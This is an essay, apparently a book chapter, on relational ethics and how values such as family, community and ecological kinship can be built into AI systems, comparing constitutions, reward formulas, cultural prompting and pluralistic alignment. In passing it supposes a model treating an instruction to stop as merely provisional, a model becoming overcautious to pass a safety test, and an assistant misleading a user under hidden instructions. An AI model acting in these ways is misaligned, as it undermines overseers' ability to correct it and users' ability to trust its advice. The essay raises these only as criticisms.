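The relational approach often describes correctly how people come to care about things, but it is harder to derive from it what they ought to care about. Slave-owning societies refused to relate to enslaved people as fellow persons, yet those people had full moral standing all along. A stray dog that nobody has named still suffers when someone kicks it. Defenders of the relational approach can answer that these were bad relations, and that we should criticise relations as well as describe them. But then they need to explain what made those relations bad, and the obvious answer is that they harmed someone who could suffer, which makes moral standing depend on a property of the individual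 again.

The approach could also give moral standing to too many things. Companies know how to make products that people grow fond of, so if attachment created moral standing, a company could give it to a product by adding a pleasant voice and having it remember users' birthdays. The company would then wrong the product by closing an unprofitable service.

In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reached the opposite conclusion from Gunkel's, although they too reject the picture of humans as self-contained minds. They see robots as artefacts through which people act on one another, and therefore as the wrong kind of thing to have rights. In their view, debates about robot rights distract from the people AI is already harming, including workers and the targets of biased systems. So a relational view of humans doesn't automatically favour moral standing for machines. But their argument can't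 rule out moral standing for every future machine, because if an artefact could suffer, its suffering would matter even though someone had manufactured it.

Relationships do create duties even when the machine has no standing. Suppose a widow has talked to the same chatbot every evening for two years, and the company plans to delete it overnight. The company owes her a warning, and perhaps a copy of the conversations, even if the program feels nothing. When a being has standing, relationships also help determine who owes it what. Nobody may kick a stray dog, but only the family that took a dog in has a duty to feed it every day.

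Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are still right that nobody has a reliable way to detect feeling in a machine, which is a reason for caution in proportion to whatever evidence there is. People's attachment to a machine adds little to that evidence, because people also grow attached to things that plainly feel nothing, such as old cars. Counting opinions doesn't help either. Most of Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents said that an ideal AI would have feelings, but they were describing what they wanted, which isn't evidence that existing machines feel anything.

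If evidence appeared that a machine was suffering, people would need a much better reason to shut it down than that they had finished with it. They might sometimes have one, just as governments can have good reason to confine people during outbreaks of deadly disease even though those people have moral standing.

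## How can such values be built into AI systems, and what happens when they conflict?

A company that wants its assistant to give weight to families, communities or rivers can publish a commitment, train a model on written principles, add instructions before each conversation, or score the model's answers and train on the scores. The most general wording is the easiest to agree on but resolves the fewest conflicts. The more specific methods change what a model tells people, but they require someone to decide how much weight to give a river compared with a sister who needs money.

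### Public principles

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which contains one of the plainest official statements of a holistic worldview. They agreed that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when its parts can thrive, and they listed flourishing ecosystems among the values AI should serve.

Governments promised very little by adopting the Recommendation, which isn't a treaty. States apply it voluntarily and are asked to report to UNESCO on what they have done, and people defending a river can't use it to sue a company. The wording could also support either side in a planning dispute. A data centre's developer could argue that the building connects people worldwide, and neighbours downstream could reply that it damages an ecosystem.

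In June 2019 an expert committee set up by China's science ministry published eight governance principles for AI. The first, "harmony and friendliness", is that AI should conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines. The principles carried no penalties, but harmony now has some legal force. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony. Companies still have to guess whether officials think a chatbot serves harmony by helping an employee with her complaint or by talking her out of it.

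### What developers write for their own models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It gives Claude an unranked list of considerations to weigh, including human relationships, communities and traditions, the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally, and personal autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. A model trained this way has reason to mention the siblings, and perhaps the fish, to the woman with the riverside land, but it has no instruction about which consideration should take priority.

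OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business running the assistant, then the user's. Businesses and users can change many of the defaults. On contested moral questions, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views fairly. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, mainly to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Its stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity", which does not include other species.

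Both companies can rewrite these documents when they choose. A user who thinks a model has not followed one of the documents can complain to the company, but the company itself decides whether the complaint is valid.

### Telling a model which culture to imitate

The easiest technical method is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as someone from a given country would, as Lu and colleagues did. In 2024 Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared several GPT models' answers to survey questions with those of people in 107 countries and territories. For the newer models, cultural prompting brought the answers closer to those of local people in 71 to 81 per cent of those places.

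*Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) examines how much the form of a question affects the match between a model's answers and those of real people from a given country. GPT-4o was told to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either chose an option at once, reasoned first, or gave its opinion in a setting such as an editorial or a radio interview. For China, the similarity to real people's answers was 0.60 when it chose at once, 0.68 when it reasoned first and 0.65 when it gave its opinion in one of these settings (higher is closer). The other countries showed the same order, though the margins of error overlap.

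The open settings had a bigger effect on whether the model answered the question at all. Between 29 and 40 per cent of those replies fitted neither option, compared with less than 5 per cent when the model reasoned first. Bravansky and colleagues left such replies out of the similarity scores, which is reasonable for comparing distributions but may discard the answers that matter here. For example, if the model wrote an editorial arguing that an heir should wait until her family has met, the reply would fit neither "sell" nor "keep".

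Cultural prompting also has a model imitate a person from a particular culture, but advising someone takes a different skill. A lawyer in Taipei helps a client by knowing what the client's family expects, what the law allows, and whether the client cares about either, not by talking like the average Taiwanese person.

### Training on written rules

Training can build a value into a model's behavior. *ArGen* (Madan, 2025) presents a method for training a model on explicit policies and tests it on a medical assistant, using the principles of *ahimsa* (non-harm) and *dharma* (duty) from Indian texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*. Madan started with a small version of Meta's Llama model and about 6,000 invented health questions. The model wrote six answers to each question, and a larger model, Google's Gemini, graded them for non-harm, duty and helpfulness. A program combined the grades into a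 reward, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The formula for the reward determines what happens when the principles conflict:

reward = P × (w₁ × non-harm + w₂ × duty + w₃ × helpfulness) + S

The weights w₁ to w₃ let a high grade on one principle make up for a low grade on another. P is 1 for an answer that stays within the assistant's duties and can fall to 0 for one that seriously exceeds them, in which case high grades count for nothing. S is a further penalty of up to −1 for breaking a rule. A designer can therefore make a value negotiable by giving it a weight, or close to non-negotiable by putting it into P.

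Madan tested the best version of the trained model on 100 difficult cases. Gemini had graded the model during training, so he also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the answers independently.

| Average score (0–1) | Claude: before and after training | Gemini: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.564, 0.964 | 0.506, 0.906 |
| Non-harm | 0.772, 0.812 | 0.755, 0.902 |
| Helpfulness | 0.595, 0.551 | 0.694, 0.748 |

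The improvement in duty is large, but "duty" here means staying on medical topics. In one example, a user with a persistent cough also asks about a phone plan. The original model also gave financial advice, while the trained one discussed only the cough and politely declined to discuss the plan. That is useful in a medical assistant, but a bank could train its chatbot the same way without using the concept of dharma. In the *Gita*, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight because his relatives and teachers are in the opposing army. The poem is about what to do when duties conflict, which a rule about staying on topic doesn't address.

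Madan calls his version one person's technical interpretation and says that a real product should take its principles from a process involving the communities concerned. The weights he gives the principles show why that process matters. In one passage he gives duty 40 per cent and non-harm 30, but in another he reverses them, so readers can't tell which principle would win in a close case.

Madan also trained a version without the explicit rule penalties. According to Claude, its overall score was only 1.4 per cent lower than that of a comparable full version, and its duty score hardly changed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from Gemini's grading. This weakens the claim that outsiders can inspect the system's values by reading its rules, because they would also need to know how Gemini interprets the rules.

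He suggests that the same method could serve ubuntu, by rewarding proposals that increase consensus and solidarity and penalising content that sets individuals against the group. Nobody has tested this version. An AI forum moderator trained this way would have an incentive to silence the resident who keeps complaining about the water, an outcome Metz's later principle was meant to prevent. Consensus is easier to score than respect for someone's capacity to take part in a community, so designers short of time will probably score that instead.

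### Buddhist instructions

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) want a model's moral concern to come from how it understands the world instead of from outside rules. They use four ideas based on Buddhism. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning, emptiness means treating goals and beliefs as provisional, non-duality means not drawing a strict line between self and others, and boundless care means concern for all beings. They propose building these into AI by designing a new kind of system around them, training a model on a "wisdom charter", or rewarding a model when its step-by-step reasoning displays them.

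So far they have tested only prompts. They sent GPT-4o harmful requests from AILuminate, a standard safety test, using 100 requests either unaltered or with one of six contemplative instructions added. Another language model scored the replies against seven criteria. Most of the instructions produced significantly safer answers than the unaltered requests did, and the one combining all the principles did particularly well.

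The comparison can't show that Buddhism made the difference, because the researchers tested the contemplative instructions only against no instructions. Any thoughtful paragraph about considering consequences might have helped as much. Every request was harmful, so a model could also have scored well by becoming too cautious with everyone. A better experiment would include ordinary requests and a secular instruction of the same length.

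The principles could also conflict with each other. Under one proposed clause of the charter, no single view or goal has absolute status. If that applies to care, the model may reason its way out of caring, and if it applies to human oversight, the model may treat an instruction to stop as one more provisional view. Laukkonen and colleagues want the model to question emptiness as well, but this leaves it with no principle that it must keep. A designer could exempt a few rules from revision, though that would bring back the outside constraints they hoped to replace.

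### Rules from a public, models from a community

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers kept statements that people in different opinion groups supported, and Anthropic trained a model on them. This model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test.

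The excluded statements are more relevant here. One was that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the groups disagreed about them. A method that keeps only points of agreement will tend to omit the question of which should come first, and the model will then answer it based on whatever tendencies it learned elsewhere.

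Voting methods can preserve disagreement better. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. Suppose 60 per cent of voters support ten individualist principles and 40 per cent support ten relational ones. If the ten most popular principles win, all ten are individualist. A proportional method would choose six individualist principles and four relational ones, but the model would still have to resolve conflicts between the two kinds.

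A community can instead train its own model, as Te Hiku did for speech. In Modular Pluralism, a design by Feng and colleagues, a general model draws on smaller ones trained for particular communities, and another model merges their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which a single small model learns to produce several perspectives. The single model is easier to run, but a community can't easily remove its influence from a model trained on everyone's views, whereas it can later withdraw a separate model that it supplied.

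### Three ways to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment aims to serve several value systems at once. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one reply that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public treats as acceptable.
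- A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

The three kinds of model are easy to confuse because the same system might do some of each. If 90 per cent of a district would sell a piece of land and 10 per cent would keep it, the first kind describes both views every time. The second gives whichever view the user asks for. The third recommends selling in nine conversations out of ten.

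All three forms of pluralism need a reference group, meaning the people whose judgements define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the choice of group from the choice of form, and the group could be a whole population, a country or a smaller group within it. This choice can change the result, because an answer that only 2 per cent of a country finds reasonable may be the majority view in one valley.

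### The riverside land under three rules

The assistant talking to the woman with the riverside land could follow any of three rules. All of them affect only what the assistant asks and recommends, not her legal right to sell.

| Rule | What the assistant asks | Advice if her siblings still object | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice: help the user reach her own goals within the law | What does she need the money for? Is the price fair? Can she sell her share alone? | Sell, if the offer serves her goals | Costs to others that she doesn't mention |
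| Ubuntu: respect everyone concerned as capable of sharing a life and caring for one another | Do the siblings know why she needs the money? Could they buy her share? Who would lose water? | Try to find terms they can live with, but don't let them coerce her | The fish, unless people can befriend them |
| Kinship: treat the river as a relative, and give something back for whatever you take | How much water would the building use? What would the buyer restore? Who may speak for the river? | Refuse a buyer who would take more than the river can spare | How badly she needs the money |

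The ubuntu rule follows Metz's later theory. An assistant built on his earlier 2007 principle might press her harder to agree with her family. The kinship rule combines Kite's demand for reciprocity with Stover's limit on how much people may take.

The rules don't always favour either the woman or her siblings. If the siblings want to build holiday houses on the riverbank, the kinship rule counts against their plan as well as hers. The ubuntu rule might favour a compromise in which she sells part of her share and they build on the rest, which could be the worst outcome for the river. Under the individual-choice rule, each sibling who opened a separate chat would get help with a different plan.

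Suppose a developer puts all three values into one system and scores possible replies the way ArGen does. The grades below are invented.

| Reply | Her goals | Family | River | Equal weights | River counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sell now" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "Talk to your siblings, then decide" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| "Don't sell to this buyer" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

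With equal weights, training favours the talk. If the river counts double, training favours turning the buyer down. Nothing in the formula justifies preferring either set of weights. The developer could also disqualify any option that seriously damages the river, like P in ArGen's formula, so that "sell now" would score zero however badly the woman needed the money. That might be right if the data centre would kill the river, but seems excessive if it would warm the water by half a degree. Most of the moral argument is therefore about the weights and the threshold for disqualification, which users seldom see.

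### The same land and three kinds of pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic assistant would tell the woman that reasonable people might sell, offer the share to her siblings first, sell only with a limit on water use, or keep the land for the river's sake. It could explain what each choice assumes. This would help her if she hadn't considered the alternatives, but she would still have to choose among them by Friday, when the buyer wants an answer. The assistant could then ask which reasons she shares.

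Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. If the designers think a river can't be an ancestor, the assistant might present the fourth answer only as a wish to protect wildlife. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to preserve diversity can still select one answer. If an assistant describes four views fairly but always recommends the first, the effect on most users is the same as if it had presented only that view.

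With a steerable assistant, she could write, "My grandmother treated this river as family. Help me think it through as she would have." The assistant should then reason from the kinship rule throughout. Adding the word "ancestor" to ordinary financial advice wouldn't be faithful. Faithfulness is hard to judge from a single answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that models with very different decision processes can reach similarly accurate results. An assistant might say "don't sell" for the river's sake or because it expects the price to rise. The earlier test, which varied whether the fish died, would help show which reason it was following.

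It also matters who does the steering. The woman might be using a free assistant on the data-centre company's website, with hidden instructions to emphasise personal freedom. By following them, the assistant would mislead her about whose perspective she was getting.

A distributional assistant would give her the same answers as the people around her, in the same proportions. Suppose 70 per cent of her district would sell, 20 per cent would sell only with the family's agreement, and 10 per cent would never sell. If she asked ten times, it would tell her to sell about seven times, to sell only if her family agreed about twice, and never to sell about once. Such a model could help a researcher predict survey results, but the advice she got from it would depend on chance. Telling her the percentages would be more useful, though most of her neighbours could be wrong about her family and about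 the river.

### Can individual ratings represent a shared duty?

Developers ask raters to choose between two replies, then fit a formula that gives each reply a score. The more people prefer one reply to the other, the wider the gap between the two scores. The developers then train the model to produce replies that score highly. Some critics think this method can't capture duties that people hold in common.

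Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) state the objection most strongly in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, arguing that training on preferences "cannot represent relational ethics at all" because relational obligations aren't preferences. Their framework, Relate, concerns the obligations that arise when a company designs a machine people become attached to. In February 2023 the maker of the companion app Replika removed its romantic features without warning, and many users grieved. On the app's Reddit forum, the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. Comparing two replies would not have revealed this danger, because it came from months of attachment followed by a sudden change.

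Pasandi and Pasandi make a good case about companion apps, but a village's duty not to sell land without a meeting is a different kind of obligation, and they don't test whether ratings can represent it. Bravansky and colleagues don't test this either, because they compared one model's answers with national surveys and didn't train anything on pooled ratings.

Averaging can represent a common duty quite well. If all the raters come from a valley where heirs must hold a family meeting before selling, and all of them prefer replies that mention it, the model will learn to mention it. Averaging works poorly when these raters are a small part of a larger pool. Suppose 50 raters out of 1,000 come from the valley, and the other 950 prefer "it's your decision". Under the usual formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 950/50, or about 2.9. A model trained hard to get high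 scores will give the majority's answer almost every time, including in the valley. A distributional model would mention the meeting in one conversation out of 20, which is hardly better for people in the valley, who need a model that mentions it when their rule applies.

Ratings also leave out the reasons behind a choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a choice between two replies doesn't let raters separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. For example, ten fishermen who have agreed on a quota might each want his own assistant to help him catch a little more, but want everyone's assistant to respect the quota. All ten may vote for overfishing if a developer asks which reply they would like to receive, but for the quota if the developer asks which reply everyone should receive. Both averages would be accurate, but only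 the second question concerns their duty to respect the quota.

However, ratings can't reproduce a duty's authority, because members of a group can often change a shared rule only by acting together. If six out of ten heirs privately tell a rating company that they would rather skip the family meeting, the rule requiring it still stands until the heirs meet and abolish it. To respect such a duty, an assistant needs to know what the group decided and by what procedure, which a written rule can record but thousands of private choices can't.

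"Averaging" also describes the formula only loosely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the formula can behave like a Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the options and each option earns a point for every option ranked below it. For example, ten raters might compare the replies "sell", "consult your family first" and "never sell". Six rank them in that order, and four rank "consult" first, "never sell" second and "sell" last. First place earns two points and second place earns one, so "consult" wins by 14 points to 12, even though six of the ten raters prefer "sell". Without "never sell", which nobody ranked first, "sell" would win. A developer could therefore change what a model learns about family duty by changing which replies raters get to compare.

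*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions all at once. It proposes that a model learn each person's preferences instead. This would help the raters from the valley with their own decisions but do little for a shared duty, because the woman's assistant would learn to favour the sale and her brother's would learn to favour the holiday houses. The family would still need to meet, and each of them would come better prepared to argue their own side.

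### What to assume about a stranger

A company could avoid some of these mistakes by adjusting answers to the user's country, which it can often guess from her internet connection. But national averages are a poor guide to individuals. Even for the two countries with the widest difference in collectivism described earlier, if we picked one person from each and used the averages to guess which was more collectivist, we would be wrong nearly one time in four. The people misjudged are often those with the most to lose, such as a daughter who left home to escape the expectations that the assistant repeats to her.

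Knowing a person's country helps an AI assistant more with facts than with values. The law where the land lies may require every heir's signature, and the assistant should check. It has much less reason to infer from the woman's passport that she wants her brother's permission. If it relies on a cultural assumption, it should tell her so that she can correct it. A hidden instruction to answer as an average person from her country would prevent her from doing so.

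No default is neutral when an assistant knows nothing about the user. If it considers only her goals, it leans towards individual choice, and if it starts with her siblings, it suggests that they have a say. Some mistakes do more harm than others, though. Asking a confirmed individualist how her family usually makes such decisions wastes only a few seconds. Assuming that a user ought to defer to her family could do much more harm if her relatives are putting pressure on her.

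A sensible default would therefore be for the assistant to ask one or two questions whose answers could change its advice, mention serious effects on other people and on the river, and leave the decision to her. It should also accept "I've already thought about my family" as an answer. This default still gives the individual the final choice, and a strict collectivist could fairly object to that. But a woman whose family decides together can tell the assistant so, whereas one whose family decides for her may not feel free to tell it anything.

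### Who may change the rules?

ArGen stores its rules in ordinary program files, and Madan suggests that a company's staff could change them within minutes, without retraining the model. In his demonstration the rules only affected training, so he hasn't shown that changing them in a running system would work. If it did, a hospital could quickly remove a dangerous rule. But the data-centre company could also delete the line about rivers from its assistant the night before a public meeting.

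*Positive Alignment*, a later paper by Laukkonen and colleagues on human and ecological flourishing, calls for "polycentric" governance, meaning many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Under this approach, a user could choose the perspective from which she wants advice, and a community could set rules for the use of its language and records. The developer could still correct or stop the system, but would have to publish changes to the rules so that people could see who had made them.

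*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, warns that a community's preferences can do harm even when they are coherent and locally legitimate. If everyone in a fair negotiation shares a harmful value, the negotiation may endorse it. For example, village elders could vote unanimously that the local assistant should report young women who ask about contraception. A human-rights minimum would block that rule if the developer had to enforce the minimum and the elders couldn't vote to remove it. The young women would also need a way to use a different assistant without asking the elders.

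Separate centres of control work less well when communities share something they can't divide, such as a river. A town upstream might adopt the individual-choice rule while a people downstream adopts the kinship rule. Each community's assistant could then follow its own rule consistently, with the upstream one helping a farmer drill a well and the downstream one helping a fisherman object. Neither community can settle the dispute by changing its own rules, so they would have to take it to a river council, a court or a parliament.
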